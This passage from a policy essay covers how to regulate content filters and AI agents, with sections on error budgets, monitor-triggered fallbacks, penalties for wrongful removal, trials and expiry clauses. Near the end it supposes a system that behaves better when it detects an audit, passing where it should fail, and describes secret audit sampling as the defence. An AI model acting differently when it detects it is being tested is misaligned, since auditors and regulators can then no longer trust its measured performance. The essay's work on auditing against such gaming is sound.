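Dividing the work is still a good idea for filters, but with a simpler test. The authority would also have to choose a ratio of misses to false alarms, because a single tolerated failure rate doesn't distinguish between them.

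### Error budgets and the price of a fallback

In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss argues that an approval should state a failure rate, how confident the tester is, which mix of cases it covers and when it expires. Any change to the system would end the approval.

A regulator's *error budget* is the total risk it accepts, over repeated applications, of approving a system that should be rejected. In deVadoss's simulation, a company applied 24 times, and some of its systems should have been rejected because their failure rate was exactly at the limit. When the regulator used the same test each time, it approved at least one of these systems in 23% of the simulations. Halving the accepted risk at each new application reduced this to 1%, but it also reduced the share of acceptable systems that were approved from 94% to 21%. The budget should apply to each company rather than each product,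 because a company could otherwise reset it by splitting one product into several.

Approval also has to cover what happens when a system deteriorates. In another simulation, a system handled 2,000 cases, and its failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through. A monitor detected the change an average of 55 cases later and switched the remaining cases to a fallback, such as human staff, which cost extra but failed only 1% of the time. This cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41.

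That was an improvement only if the fallback cost less than the harm it prevented. The fallback prevented 19 failures per 100 cases, so if each failure does $100 of harm, it was worth up to $19 a case. Using it reduced the total loss by about $3,800 at $15 a case, but increased the loss by $950 at $20 a case, even though there were 179 fewer failures. When the failure rate rose only to 8%, the fallback was worth $7 a case, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of the simulations.

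Before requiring that every alarm stop an AI agent or hold back messages, lawmakers should weigh the delay and the need for extra staff against the failures prevented.

### Lowering the cost of a mistake

A law can also reduce the harm from each error by matching the consequence to the detector's confidence. The next table shows a hypothetical division of the 900 correct and 9,990 false flags from the service where one item in 1,000 is harmful.

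| Detector's score | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 10 | 98% | Remove at once |
| Middle | 300 | 980 | 23% | A reviewer decides |
| Low | 100 | 9,000 | 1% | Warn the sender |

This approach makes 100 fewer correct removals than removing everything the detector flags, but it avoids 9,000 wrongful ones, and reviewers can prevent many of the 980 with middling scores. It works only if the scores are informative. GPTZero's scores are nearly all-or-nothing, so hardly any would fall in the middle.

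*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. Each rule for the agent comes with a response, such as blocking the action, slowing the agent down or asking a person, and the designer must declare each check's operating point in advance. The number of questions sent to people depends on how many reviewers are available, because waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach capacity. If one reviewer can handle an average of ten alerts an hour, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 24 minutes when eight alerts arrive an hour, and nearly two hours when 9.5 do. Under *SARC*, an action is refused if nobody can review it before it becomes irreversible. Refusing is safe for a large payment but could be harmful for an urgent repair, so the calculation should include the harm from refusing.

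Penalties for wrongful removal can offset the one-sided liability that makes companies remove too much. If a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful removal and carries a fine of €1,000, a wrongful removal should carry one of €200. The fines also need to account for undetected errors. If the authorities learn of one miss in ten but only one wrongful removal in 100, the fine for a proven wrongful removal should be €2,000.

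Such penalties may change the kind of mistakes companies make more than the number. In Fiala and Husovec's maze experiment, platforms that risked paying for wrongful removals made them in 19% of first decisions, compared with 30% for the other platforms. They also wrongly kept posts in 18% of decisions instead of 12%, though that difference could be due to chance. If that difference is real, the threat of a penalty improved first decisions only when wrongly keeping a post is considered less than about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly removing one.

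### Trials and expiry dates

Testing the detector can't show how people will react to the filter. A government could first have companies run the filter and count its flags without acting on them, although this would still involve scanning people's messages. It could then require the filter on randomly chosen services and compare them with the rest.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) reports such a trial, which randomly varied how inspectors monitored Chilean vendors who were selling fish illegally and used mystery shoppers to check for hidden sales. Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones. Very frequent visits backfired because vendors learned faster how to cheat. A mandate based only on how well inspectors recognise illegal fish would not have accounted for either effect.

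A trial of filters would be biased if offenders moved from services with a filter to services without one. Harm would decrease on the filtered services and increase on the others, so the filters would seem to prevent harm that they had only displaced. Researchers would need to measure total harm across both groups of services.

An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a filter, but it doesn't guarantee they will have evidence. The EU's 2021 exemption for scanning private messages was temporary and required companies to report their errors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) found that the law gave companies no template, so their figures were often not comparable. The companies also combined the errors of all their detection technologies into one figure, and only one of the five gave the volume of EU data it had scanned.

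The European Commission found in its second report that these problems persisted. Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* quotes that report's statement that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning was proportionate.

The exemption lapsed in April 2026 because negotiations failed, not because anyone had shown that scanning didn't work. Four large companies said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*.

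A better clause would end a mandate unless an independent evaluator, using a common method for measuring errors, found that it met a standard set at the start. The law would also need separate penalties for failing to report errors, or a company that disliked the mandate could withhold its data and wait for the law to expire. Drug regulation offers a precedent for making approval depend on later evidence. As deVadoss points out, US regulators can approve a drug early on condition that its maker carries out further studies, and withdraw the approval if those studies fail.

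### Do numerical limits date quickly and invite gaming?

Critics of numerical limits are right that the limits can quickly become outdated. Detectors of AI images can become much worse at catching new examples within a few years, so a minimum detection rate that was achievable when a law passed could soon be impossible to meet. A limit can also become too lenient. If detectors improve until they wrongly flag only one item in 100,000, a 1% cap on wrongful flags gives companies no reason to use the better detectors.

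Filtering technology changes quickly, which is a reason to keep error rates out of the statute itself. The statute could instead state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and require the regulator to recalculate the caps on error rates every year. That ratio is a value judgment, so it should change much more slowly than the technology. The UK grades evidence instead of setting numbers, which avoids outdated limits, but companies then don't know how many false alarms are too many.

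Companies can also game an error-rate limit by misdescribing their mix of cases. In deVadoss's simulations, companies that described their own mix, with no penalty for misdescribing it, won approval 46% of the time for systems that should have failed. A heavy enough penalty cut this to 0.2%.

A system may also perform better when it detects a test. Suppose its true failure rate is 6%, the limit is 5%, and it fails 60% less often on cases it detects as part of an audit. If it detects every such case, it passes the audit 74% of the time. deVadoss proposes choosing the audit cases secretly from real traffic and revealing the choice only afterwards, which reduces the pass rate to 0.2%. An auditor could similarly check a secret random sample of a filter's decisions, but somebody would have to read the sampled items, which is a serious drawback if they are private messages.

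Companies can game vague standards too, such as the EU's "to the maximum extent possible", but a company that misses a published limit has to explain why. But a limit is useful only if someone can check whether companies meet it. If a law set a minimum detection rate for new child abuse images, for example, nobody could verify that companies met it.
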